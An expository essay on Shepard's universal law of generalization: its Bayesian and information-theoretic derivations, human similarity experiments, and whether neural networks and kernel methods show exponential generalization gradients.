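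Shepard replies that Gaussian curves appear when people have trouble seeing or hearing the difference between the stimuli, which Chater and Vitányi find plausible. Random errors of measurement usually have a Gaussian distribution, and they blur the sharp peak of the exponential curve. The law would then apply only where people can easily tell the stimuli apart. This narrows the law considerably, but his explanation can be tested, because making the stimuli easier to distinguish should turn a Gaussian curve into an exponential one.

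Researchers still dispute how much of generalisation comes from perception. Two critics reanalysed earlier data from Yu, Verheyen and Zaman and concluded that a higher-level rule based on similarity explained the data better. In *Beyond Dichotomies in Generalization Research* (2025), Yu and colleagues argue that the reanalysis contains flaws and inconsistencies.

Ghirlanda and Enquist's 2003 review of animal experiments, *A century of generalization*, covers Gaussian gradients and a second difficulty, *peak shift*. A pigeon rewarded for pecking at a green light, but not at a slightly yellower one, often pecks most at a light less yellow than the rewarded one. Shepard's derivation doesn't allow this, because the rewarded light is certain to be inside the region and no other light can have a probability higher than 1.

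The psychologist Kenneth Spence had explained peak shift decades earlier by subtracting a gradient centred on the unrewarded item from one centred on the rewarded item. His explanation needs rounded gradients. Suppose the rewarded item is at 0, the unrewarded one is at −1, and the unrewarded item's gradient is halved before it is subtracted. With e^(−d²), the peak moves to about 0.16. With e^(−d), which comes to a point at the trained item, the peak stays at exactly 0. Peak shift therefore suggests either that the underlying gradient is rounded or that the animal is unsure where the rewarded item was. The second possibility fits Shepard's reply about perceptual noise.

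### Learning from several examples

The exponential gradient describes how a learner should generalise after a single encounter. As the learner sees more items with and without the consequence, Shepard and Kannappan expect the gradient to approach the region's true outline. They built a small network with 20 input units representing a series of stimuli, such as tones. Its successive layers of hidden units responded to wider ranges of these stimuli. Training on one stimulus produced an exponential gradient. Adding a second rewarded stimulus produced a second peak, and adding an unrewarded neighbour produced a sharp drop at the boundary between the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli.

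Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) extended the theory to any number of examples and any kind of candidate set. A candidate h can be an interval, but it can equally be a category or an arithmetical rule. The probability that a new item y has the property is the total probability of the candidates that contain it:

P(y has it | examples) = Σ P(h | examples), summed over all h that contain y.

Their main addition is the *size principle*. If h is the true set and someone picks n examples from it at random, the probability of getting those particular examples is 1/|h|ⁿ, where |h| is the number of items in h. Each new example therefore makes small sets that fit the examples more probable relative to larger sets that also fit.

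Tenenbaum illustrated this with a number game. A learner has to guess a rule for choosing whole numbers from 1 to 100, and is given 16 as an example. There are 50 even numbers in that range, but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If both sets seemed equally likely beforehand, the powers of two are now 50/6, or about 8, times as likely. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. The learner should now expect 32 and reject 17, although 17 is much nearer to 16.

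The principle also changes the curve for a single example. Shepard's calculation weights each interval in proportion to its size s. If the trained item is a random draw from the region, the factor 1/s cancels that weight, and the density of sizes returns to μe^(−μs). The gradient is then about 0.15 at μx = 1 and 0.04 at μx = 2. It is still convex but no longer exactly exponential, so the precise form of the law depends on how the learner came across the example.

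Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the size principle on similarity ratings. They treated the similarity of two items as the sum of the weights of their shared features. The size principle predicts that a feature's weight is inversely proportional to the number of items that have it, so "barks" should count for more than "has legs". The logarithm of a feature's weight should therefore have a correlation of −1 with the logarithm of the number of items that have it.

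In 15 categories of words, such as birds and tools, the average correlation was −0.43. In 17 further sets of words it was −0.63, but several of those values are based on very few features. The −1.00 for fish comes from only two, and two points always lie on a line. For five sets of 120 photographs, with 4,096 yes-or-no features taken from an image network, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to −0.48. Almost all the correlations had the predicted sign, but the relation is much looser than the principle predicts, and Peterson and Griffiths could not identify what made it stronger in some sets than in others.

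This Bayesian version also weakens Tversky's objections, because it no longer needs a psychological space. The probability of generalising from x to y is the weight of the candidates that contain both, divided by the weight of those that contain x. Generalising from y to x divides by the weight of those that contain y instead, so the two probabilities can differ. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, note that the model is equivalent to a special case of Tversky's own theory, in which similarity depends on shared and unshared features.

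### Other routes to an exponential

Chater and Vitányi wanted a derivation that would also cover stories, faces and other things that are hard to represent in a space with a few dimensions. They define distance using K(b|a), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces b when given a. A photograph and its negative differ at every pixel, but K is tiny because "swap black and white" is a short program.

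They assume that some program could compute the probabilities of a person's responses to each stimulus. If so, the probability of giving b's response to a is close to 2^(−K(b|a)) for almost all items. Substituting this into Shepard's formula gives

g(a, b) ≈ constant × 2^(−½[K(a|b) + K(b|a)]),

which is an exponential function of the summed program lengths. K can also differ between the two directions, since deleting detail takes a shorter program than adding it. That matches the finding that people tend to mistake complex things for simple ones.

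The result is loose because it is so general. The "constant" includes an error factor of up to 2^(K(Pr)), where K(Pr) is the length of the program that describes the person's response probabilities. If that program is only 100 bits long, the factor can reach about 10³⁰, so the theorem hardly constrains an experiment with twenty tones. K also reflects patterns that nobody can see. Chater and Vitányi give the example of two chequerboards that encode the digits of π and of π², which are very close by this measure but look like two random patterns to a person.

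*Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (Sims, 2018) starts from limited capacity instead. A perceptual system can transmit only a limited number of bits about a stimulus, so it has to make some errors, and a well-designed system avoids the costly ones. Information theory shows that, under the best policy, the probability of perceiving x as y is proportional to q(y)·e^(−βc(x,y)), where q(y) is how often the system reports y overall, c is the cost of the error, and β is larger when capacity is greater. If costs are symmetrical and correct answers cost nothing, the other terms cancel in Shepard's formula and g = e^(−βc) exactly. This is Shepard's law only if cost grows in proportion to psychological distance. If cost grows with the square of the distance, the gradient is Gaussian.

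In *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, Frank (2018) argues that none of this machinery is necessary. He starts from the premise that a law shouldn't depend on arbitrary features of the measuring scale, such as where its zero is. If moving the zero by any amount a only multiplies the curve by a constant, so that g(d + a) = g(d)·g(a), then the only smoothly decreasing curves that qualify are exponentials. Frank acknowledges that exceptions to the law are often Gaussian, a form the same reasoning gives if the natural scale is squared distance.

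All three arguments yield an exponential in some quantity, whether program length, cost or position on a suitable scale. This is easier to achieve than it looks, because any decreasing curve becomes exponential if distance is redefined as −log g. It is harder to explain why this quantity should also behave like distance in a space with few dimensions. Shepard's derivation does more to address this, since it starts from regions in such a space and rules out some curves altogether.

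### Mistakes and deliberate judgments

Shepard's theory concerns a learner who knows that two stimuli are different and decides to treat them alike, but much of his evidence consists of mistakes by people told to keep the stimuli apart. Chater and Vitányi suspected that the law applies better to lapses of memory than to deliberate generalisation, where people use many different strategies. In one study they describe, people classified items that fell between a varied category and a uniform one. Some chose the varied category and others the uniform one, and making the categories differ more shifted people's choices in opposite directions. As of 2003 they knew of no experiment that had tested the law on deliberate generalisation in an identification task.

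Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, later collected deliberate judgments on a large scale. They used three of Peterson and colleagues' sets of 120 photographs (animals, fruits and vegetables), which came with 214,200 similarity ratings. They then asked 2,406 people in the United States how likely the animal in the right image was to have enzyme X132 if the animal in the left image had it, and received 390,819 answers. The enzyme was fictitious, so participants could not rely on knowledge of biology.

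Marjieh and colleagues used Shepard's formula to convert the answers into values of g and scaled each set of judgments into four dimensions. They then fitted several curves to the plot of g against distance, including an exponential, ae^(−bd) + c, and a quadratic. Both had three parameters, and the quadratic could bend in either direction. The table gives the share of variance that each curve explained and the correlation between two random halves of the ratings, which shows how noisy the judgments were.

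| Judgment | Exponential | Quadratic | Straight line | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, animals | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Similarity, fruits | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Similarity, vegetables | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Enzyme, animals | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Enzyme, fruits | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Enzyme, vegetables | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

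The quadratic was convex in all six cases. A much more flexible 20-piece curve never explained more than an extra 0.01 of the variance. Each set had 7,140 pairs and only 480 coordinates, so the scaling procedure had limited freedom to create the shape. These results are good evidence that the gradient is convex for complex, natural images.

It is weaker evidence for an exponential in particular, since the quadratic did almost as well. The fitted exponentials also levelled off at a constant, c, which Shepard's formula sets to zero. For the enzyme question, c was 0.15 for animals, 0.28 for fruits and 0.38 for vegetables, perhaps because people thought any two vegetables might well share an enzyme. The bend was also much less pronounced in the enzyme judgments, which are the closest to what Shepard's theory describes. For those judgments, the exponential explained only about 0.02 more of the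 variance than a straight line.

Similarity ratings and enzyme judgments also differed from each other, with correlations of 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise accounts for some of the difference, but people may also attend to different features when they rate similarity and when they guess at hidden properties. Marjieh and colleagues built a separate space from each set of judgments. A harder test of the law would use distances from the similarity ratings to predict the enzyme judgments.

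### Rules as well as similarity

Psychologists long argued over whether people generalise by comparing new cases with old ones or by applying rules. Wu and colleagues consider the argument largely settled in favour of theories that combine the two. Shepard's derivation can be read as such a theory, because each candidate region is a rule with a sharp boundary, and averaging over many such rules produces the smooth gradient.

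The combination matters most when people have to go beyond anything they have seen. In *function learning* experiments, people learn how one quantity depends on another, such as how test scores depend on hours of study, and then predict outcomes for new values. Their predictions can be higher or lower than any outcome they were shown, and tend to continue trends in a straight line. A gradient of similarity to past examples doesn't explain this, whatever its shape.

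One leading account of these results, Gaussian process regression, assigns probabilities to whole functions and uses a kernel to express how similar two inputs are. The usual kernel, e^(−d²/2λ²), is a Gaussian function of the distance d between the inputs. Other kernels encode straight lines or repeating cycles, and adding or multiplying kernels combines their assumptions. Models that average over explicit rules can combine them in a similar way, but there are soon too many candidate rules to check them all. According to Wu and colleagues, how people manage this with limited memory and time is an open question.

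## Whether distances inside networks follow the universal law

The claim that neural networks follow Shepard's law could refer to any of four graphs. Each plots a quantity that falls as distance grows, but the quantity and the source of the distances differ from graph to graph.

| Name | What falls | Which distance | What a steep fall that flattens would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human curve | People's similarity judgments or generalisation | Distance in a space inferred from people's responses | Shepard's law holds for people |
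| Mixed curve | The same human judgments | Distance between a network's representations | The network spaces items roughly as people do |
| Transfer curve | The effect on one item of a response the network learned for another | Distance between the two items, ideally in the network's own space | The network itself generalises as Shepard described |
| Accuracy curve | How often a network is right | Distance from a test item to the training examples | The network is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs |

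If a developer teaches a network to give one photograph of a horse the new label "blick", the transfer curve shows how strongly the network then applies that label to photographs of a zebra, a cow and a teapot. If the label spread equally to every photograph, the transfer curve would be flat. The network's distances could still match human judgments perfectly, and the mixed curve would then look just as Shepard predicted. Accuracy is a separate question because it depends on whether a zebra really is a blick.

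Marjieh and colleagues measured the human curve. Most of the recent evidence about networks concerns the mixed curve.

### Human judgments against network distances

Carstensen, Favila and Frankland (2025) ran the largest test in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization*. They used all six of Peterson and colleagues' sets of 120 photographs (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set). First they repeated Marjieh and colleagues' analysis and found convex human curves in every set, including the three that the earlier analysis had not covered. Then they replaced the human-derived distances with distances from 24 vision models.

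The models came from eight families. Some were trained on category labels, some on captions (CLIP among them), some on unlabelled images, and one, DreamSim, on human similarity judgments. For each model, Carstensen and colleagues used the last hidden layer to compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of photographs in a set. They rescaled the distances so that the closest pair was at 0 and the furthest at 1, divided this range into 100 equal bins, and averaged the human ratings in each bin. They fitted four curves to the averages and scored each curve on held-out data. The typical error is on the ratings' scale of 0 to 1.

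| Curve | Formula | Mean R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ae^(−bx²) + c | 0.85 | 0.064 |
| Quadratic | ax² + bx + c | 0.84 | 0.072 |
| Exponential | ae^(−bx) + c | 0.82 | 0.075 |
| Straight line | ax + b | 0.68 | 0.102 |

The three curved formulas outperformed the straight line in every model family, and Euclidean distance gave similar results. The quadratic could bend either way, and more than 83% of its fits were convex. When raw pixel differences replaced a model's distances, no curved formula reliably outperformed the line.

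On average, human similarity judgments fall steeply and then flatten as distance in these networks increases. Whether this follows Shepard's law depends on how loosely one reads the law. Carstensen and colleagues count a Gaussian as a version of it, though Shepard's derivation rules out Gaussians.

I wouldn't read much into the Gaussian's win in any case, and the reason is geometrical.

 

For vectors of length one, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so a curve that is exponential in cosine distance is Gaussian in Euclidean distance. The rescaling also matters because it moves the zero point to the distance of the closest pair. An exponential curve stays exponential after this shift, but the peak of a Gaussian moves to the new zero point. The data are much stronger evidence that the curve bends than that it follows any particular formula.

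Carstensen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of distance directly. Model distance explained about 87% of the variance in human-derived distance, and pixel differences explained 8%. The best-fitting line was roughly

human distance = 0.08 + 0.80 × model distance.

If similarity is exponential in the quantity on the left, it must also be exponential in model distance, because the 0.08 only multiplies the curve by a constant. The mixed curve therefore gets its shape largely from the human curve, and it includes no network responses.

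The 87% is for bin averages, which are much easier to predict than single pairs. Each set has 7,140 pairs, or about 71 per bin if they were spread evenly. Suppose distance explained only 10% of the variance among single pairs. Averaging 71 pairs would shrink the unexplained part from 90% of the original variance to about 1.3%, so distance would explain 10/11.3, or 89%, of the variance among bin averages. The fits to unbinned data were worse, though they favoured the same conclusions. The contrast with pixels still holds, since both figures come from binned data.

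The fitted curves also underestimated the similarity of pairs that people rated as very alike. Two photographs of giraffes, for example, may be further apart in a network than human ratings suggest. Any imperfect predictor would show some of this underestimation, because Carstensen and colleagues sorted the pairs by human rating, and the highest-rated pairs include many that lie above the curve by chance. Sorting by model distance would be a better test.

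DreamSim, which was trained on human judgments, did no better than the other models, which Carstensen and colleagues found somewhat surprising. A version of CLIP fit best. The mixed curve evidently doesn't require training on human judgments.

*Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), a smaller study, measured how people actually generalised, rather than using similarity ratings. It examined how names that people had agreed on for some abstract shapes, called tangrams, carried over to shapes they had not discussed. The distances between shapes came from a CLIP model fine-tuned on tangrams. The results again favoured a curve over a straight line, but not the exponential in particular. A quadratic predicted them best, the exponential did somewhat worse, and the line did clearly worst.

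### Small networks built to follow the law

The earliest network studies did measure transfer. The exponential gradient in Shepard and Kannappan's network came from the way they wired it.

Suppose that units in each layer respond to one more neighbouring stimulus than units in the layer below, and that activation shrinks by a factor r with each layer. A unit at height h then has activation rʰ. Training connects each active unit to the response with a weight proportional to its activation. Two stimuli d steps apart share no units below height d, and they share h − d + 1 units at each height h from there up. The response to the second stimulus is the sum of weight times activation over the shared units:

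Σ (h − d + 1) r²ʰ, summed over h ≥ d, which equals r²ᵈ × a constant.

With r = 0.8, each step reduces the response to 64% of its previous value. If activation didn't shrink and the layers stopped at height H, the same sum would give (H − d + 1)(H − d + 2)/2, a quadratic that is also convex but reaches zero. The overlap between the units makes the curve convex, and the exponential form comes from the shrinkage. Shepard and Kannappan built that shrinkage into the model because it matches the least committal assumption about the sizes of consequential regions.

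They also let the lower connections learn, and earlier learning then changed the transfer curve. After the network had learned ten responses in succession, all with the same boundary between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli, a new response trained on a single stimulus dropped more sharply at that boundary.

In *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, Gluck (1991) obtained an approximately exponential gradient from a network that represents a stimulus by its features and by every pair of its features. A stimulus with four features therefore activates ten units, four for single features and six for pairs. Changing one feature leaves six of those units active, changing two leaves three, and changing three leaves one. After training on the original stimulus alone, the network's response is proportional to the number of original units still active,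 so it falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 as more features change. Gluck pointed out that this representation is equivalent to a special case of Shepard's theory. The network is therefore an example of how the theory can be implemented, but it is not evidence that networks trained for other purposes will behave the same way.

### A network trained on camouflaged animals

In *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) tested whether a network would follow the law without being built to. They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on 15 classes of animal, using 3,019 photographs, 1,825 of which showed camouflaged animals. For each test image, they plotted the activation of the correct class's output unit against the image's distance from the centre of its class. They measured this distance in a three-dimensional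 space made from all 15 output activations.

When Rustom and colleagues used the average position of the class as its centre, the plot split into two branches, one rising with distance and one falling. They therefore searched the space for a "true center" from which activation would fall steadily. Activation declined almost linearly from that point, whereas they note that biological curves are exponential or Gaussian.

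Both results may reflect geometry more than generalisation. The activation on the vertical axis is also one of the 15 numbers that define the space. Images with unusually high or low activation therefore lie away from the average, which would give two branches. A centre far out in the direction of high activation would turn these into a single falling line. The search also favoured falling curves, so finding one is weak evidence for the law.

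In a network trained only on clear photographs, the camouflaged images fell on the same line as the clear ones, mostly near its lower end. The network correctly classified 83% of clear test images and 52% of camouflaged ones.

### Measuring transfer directly

Few studies have directly tested the transfer curve in ordinary trained networks. The two main ones make a single small training update on one example and measure its effect on other examples, but neither tests whether the curve is exponential.

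He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, divided the change in the network's output for a second input x′ by the change for the trained input x:

S(x, x′) = |f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w)| / |f(x, w⁺) − f(x, w)|,

where w and w⁺ are the weights before and after the update. On two artificial datasets, they compared S with the distance between points along the curve or surface on which the data lay. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92. In networks of the same size without the non-linear step, they were only −0.48 and −0.14. An update to such a linear network can change its output strongly even at distant points.

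These correlations establish a decline but provide little evidence of its shape. For evenly spread distances, an exact exponential that fell to 5% of its starting value would have a correlation of about −0.94 with distance, so a correlation of −0.97 is compatible with either a straight line or a moderate curve.

He and Su also updated a large ImageNet classifier on photographs of tabby cats. Its predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than its predictions for warplanes. In one example the change was 15 times as large for the tiger cat, although the warplane was closer to the tabby in raw pixels. But their relative measure averaged 4.4 for tiger cats and 6.6 for warplanes, which is the opposite order, and He and Su don't explain the discrepancy.

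As a further check, they used S to sort unlabelled images into two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. A simple network separated handwritten 5s from 9s with 89% accuracy, but accuracy on small colour photographs was at most 63% for any pair of classes. Local transfer is much easier to see in simple data than in natural images.

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) asked whether an update that reduces the loss on one image also reduces it on another. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two images, a small gradient step of size ε on the first image changes the loss on the second by about −ε g₁ · g₂. Stiffness is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 for an image and itself, 0 when the update has no effect on the other image's loss, and negative when the update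 increases that loss.

Among images of the same class, stiffness fell with distance. Fort and colleagues fitted a straight line to this decline and recorded the distance at which it reached zero. That distance shrank as training went on, and it was shorter in networks trained with larger steps, even at equal training loss. The reach of an update therefore depends on how, and for how long, the network has trained, not only on the images.

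They measured distances between pixel values, so this is the transfer curve in a physical space, where Shepard expected no common shape. But they also found that in a network trained on 100 narrow classes, stiffness was higher between classes in the same broad group, although the training labels didn't include the groups. Pixel distance would not obviously explain this. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) describes the same pattern at the level of classes, where an update on a cat changes predictions for other cats much more than for dogs.

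Transfer in language models doesn't always track similarity of meaning. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned one text containing the word "vermilion" and then gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. The probability the model had assigned to the keyword before learning the text best predicted such spillover. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing a model on one prompt also shifts its answers to unrelated prompts that share wording with it.

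### Generalising and telling things apart

A wide transfer curve helps a network treat new items like familiar ones, but it also makes different items harder to tell apart. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) calculate this loss of discrimination exactly for a simple case.

They assume that all pairs of items within a distance ε of each other are equally similar, and that pairs farther apart have no similarity. The model receives two items and a probe. In the *similarity task*, it must choose the item nearer to the probe. In the *identification task*, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the model must choose that item. It chooses each item with a probability proportional to that item's similarity to the probe, and guesses if neither is similar to it.

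Let b be the probability that a random item lies within ε of the probe, and assume it is the same everywhere in the space. In the similarity task, both items lie outside the radius with probability (1 − b)², and the model guesses. Both lie inside with probability b², and again it can do no better than guess. With probability 2b(1 − b) exactly one is inside, and the model is right. Adding these up gives the probability of success:

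p_S = ½(1 − b)² + ½b² + 2b(1 − b) = ½ + b − b².

In the identification task, the matching item is always inside, and the model has to guess only if the other item is inside as well:

p_I = 1 − b/2.

On a circle of hues, b = 0.5 means the radius covers a quarter-turn in each direction. Then p_S = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, and p_I is also 0.75.

| Share of the space within the radius (b) | Similarity task | Identification task |
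|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Widening the radius improves generalisation and worsens identification until the radius covers half the space, after which both get worse. If b varies from place to place, p_S falls by the variance of b. Identification also gets harder with more items. The probability of correct identification among n items is [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]/(nb), so at b = 0.5 it falls from 0.75 with two items to 0.20 with ten.

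The trade-off depends on the blindness beyond ε. A perfectly precise exponential could do both tasks almost without error. If two items lie at distances 0.3 and 0.4 from the probe and similarity is e^(−100d), the nearer item is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as similar. But both similarities are below 10⁻¹², so even tiny noise would obscure them. An exponential that decays more slowly keeps distant similarities above the noise but makes neighbours easier to confuse.

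Nurisso and colleagues first tested this on a small network with 50 stimuli arranged in a circle and only ten hidden units. When they trained it just to reproduce its input, identification improved but the similarity score didn't. When they trained it on the similarity task, it developed a limited radius by itself, because its final step sets negative values to zero. Within that radius, similarity declined roughly in a straight line, so the transfer curve the network learned from this distance task wasn't exponential. The formulas above matched the results only qualitatively, so Nurisso's team derived new ones for a linear decline, which fitted well. At b = 0.5, the new formulas give 0.80 for similarity and 0.85 for identification, a milder trade-off.

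The evidence is more mixed in larger networks. Nurisso and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on 200 bird species, with a loss that combined naming the species and matching the evolutionary distances between them. Giving more weight to evolutionary distance generally improved similarity judgments and worsened identification, but both scores improved at one setting of the radius.

Three small language models were less accurate at picking which of two people was born closer to a given year when that year was further from both births. Their accuracy fell as if their radius were about 70 to 80 years. Identification accuracy declined only slowly as the number of people in the prompt rose to 100, perhaps because a model can find an exact match by copying from the text without comparing years.

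Two models that process both images and text were asked which of four black shapes was nearest to a red cross, and they made more errors when the cross was far from all of them. But a cross in the middle of the picture is about equally far from all four shapes, so any slightly imprecise judge of distance would make errors there too.

The same two models provide the nearest thing to a transfer curve for a large network. Nurisso and colleagues showed them between 4 and 12 coloured squares, each with a letter, and asked which was most like a target square. They plotted the score each model gave to the wrong letters against the difference in hue. Both models' scores fell as the difference grew, then levelled off. Gemma's fell in roughly a single step, and Qwen's fell more gradually. These differences are compatible with Shepard's law, because hue is a physical scale and the models may space hues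 differently. Testing the law would require plotting the same scores against distances in each model's own representation.

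## Why a network's predictions might fade or persist with distance

Updating a network on one photograph tends to change its output less for less similar photographs. Kernel machines, an older family of methods, show how this decline can arise, and certain extremely wide networks behave exactly like them. Other networks continue a trend however far the input is from the training data.

A *kernel* K(x, x′) is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. A kernel machine keeps its training examples x₁, …, x_n and predicts

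f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_nK(x, x_n).

In *kernel regression*, the coefficients a₁, …, a_n are the ones that make the prediction correct at every training example, or nearly correct if the data are noisy.

The *Laplace kernel* is e^(−d), where d is the distance between two inputs. With a single training example of value 1, the coefficient is 1, and the prediction is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.05 at distance 3. This kernel has the form of Shepard's curve, but Shepard derived the curve from uncertainty about consequential regions, while here the programmer chooses it.

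If we add a second example with value 1, one unit to the right of the first, and keep both coefficients at 1, the prediction at each example is 1.37, so both coefficients have to drop to 0.73. Two units to the right of the second example, the prediction is then 0.73 × (e^(−2) + e^(−3)) = 0.14, which is what the second example would give by itself. In one dimension, the Laplace kernel's predictions outside the range of the data depend only on the nearest example.

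What fades here is the output, so this is a transfer curve, not an accuracy curve.

### Very wide networks

Suppose a network takes a small training step of size η on an example xᵢ with target yᵢ, using the loss ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Its output at another input x changes by about

−η (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Here ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each weight. Two inputs are similar under this kernel, the *neural tangent kernel*, if adjusting the same weights would change both outputs in the same direction.

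In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights do. In an idealised case, it stays fixed because each weight moves so little during training. The idealised network has infinitely wide layers, random starting weights with a particular scale, a linear output layer and infinitesimal training steps. Training this network to convergence with squared loss gives the same result as kernel regression, on average over the random starting weights.

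In *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, Geifman and colleagues (2020) compared this kernel with the Laplace kernel for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer. The networks had ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. For inputs of length one, which lie on a sphere, Geifman and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel of a two-layer network has the same *function space* as the Laplace kernel. Roughly, this means that weighted sums of either kernel can build the same set of functions. Chen and Xu (2020) extended the proof to any number of layers in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*. The Gaussian kernel's function space is smaller and contains only infinitely smooth functions.

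The function spaces match because both kernels come to a sharp point where the two inputs coincide. The rest of the curve can differ, so the theorem doesn't imply that wide networks generalise by Shepard's law. The similarities below come from Chen and Xu's formulas, with bias terms included, and are scaled to equal 1 for identical inputs.

| Angle between the inputs | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
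|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel, e^(−d) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Tangent kernel, six layers | 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Tangent kernel, two layers | 1 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The six-layer kernel has roughly the shape Shepard described, except that it levels off at about a third. The two-layer kernel drops by 0.14 over the first 30 degrees and 0.21 over the next 30, so it isn't convex, even though it has the same function space as the Laplace kernel. Neural tangent and Laplace kernels can also give different predictions from the same data. Matching them required a special method, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) developed.

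The theorem also applies only to inputs on the unit sphere, where no two points are more than 2 units apart, so it doesn't cover inputs far outside the data. Off the sphere, the Laplace kernel falls towards zero with distance, while the tangent kernel grows with the length of the input.

Geifman and colleagues' experiments don't single out the exponential either. On 90 small datasets, average accuracy was 82.0% with the tangent kernel, 81.1% with the Laplace kernel and 81.0% with the Gaussian. On a large particle-physics dataset, where guessing would score 50, the tangent kernel and a version of the Laplace kernel both scored about 82, while a deep network scored 88.5. One likely reason is that real networks, unlike fixed kernels, learn which differences between inputs matter.

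### Learning changes the distances

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for how networks learn this and built it into a kernel machine. Their *Recursive Feature Machine* uses a Laplace kernel, e^(−γd), with an adjustable distance:

d(x, z)² = (x − z)ᵀ M (x − z).

The matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary Euclidean distance. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

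1. Keep M fixed and fit kernel regression to the training examples.
2. At each training example, calculate g, the list of slopes showing how steeply the prediction changes with each input coordinate. Replace M with the average of ggᵀ.

Suppose the prediction rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 0.1 for each unit of the second, so g = (1, 0.1) everywhere. With γ = 1, two inputs that differ by 3 in only the first coordinate are still at distance 3, and their similarity is 0.05. If they differ by 3 in only the second coordinate, their distance is now 0.3 and their similarity is 0.74. A response can therefore fade quickly in one direction and persist much further in another.

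Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training does something similar at every layer. If W is the layer's weight matrix, WᵀW describes how the layer stretches its input. They expect WᵀW to be proportional to the average of ggᵀ, calculated for the layer's input. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 small tasks, the correlation between the two was typically above 0.85. In 12 tasks classifying photographs of faces, the most important direction in the machine's M matched that of a network's first layer with a correlation above 0.99.

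The rule also raised the kernel machine's average accuracy across the 121 tasks to 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for a fixed Laplace kernel and 79.4% for neural networks.

The learned distances need not follow the features a person would use. One of the networks could detect with 91% accuracy whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick. Giving everyone one person's lips lowered the accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, but replacing their eyes lowered it by 27. For that network, two faces with similar eyes were close together almost regardless of their lips.

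This is good evidence about which differences count, but it doesn't test Shepard's law, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose the exponential kernel themselves. Their proofs also cover only restricted cases, such as training one layer at a time. In *Feature Learning as Alignment*, Beaglehole et al. (2024) have since proved that a related alignment arises in certain high-dimensional settings. The version of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work published in *Science* in 2024 added evidence from convolutional networks and language models. Co-author Mikhail Belkin says in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn?* that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks attend selectively to their inputs.

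### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Pedro Domingos made a far broader claim in the title of his paper, *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). His proof adds up the effects of single training steps. Let f₀ be the network before training, K_t the tangent kernel at time t, and L′ᵢ(t) the slope of the loss with respect to the output for example i. Then

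f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt.

Domingos calls the integral of K_t over training the *path kernel*, K, and rewrites the formula as Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, which looks like a kernel machine.

The formula is exact for infinitesimal steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends it to the noisy, finite steps of the optimisers people use in practice. The extended formula gives the network's expected output, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size. It assumes smooth units, which excludes ReLUs.

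The name "kernel machine" is a problem because each coefficient aᵢ changes with the input x, as Domingos acknowledges. Each aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ). If coefficients may depend on x, almost any function has the required form. With one training example, you can set a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) wherever K isn't zero. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) concludes that the network's rate of change during training, rather than the trained network, is exactly a kernel machine.

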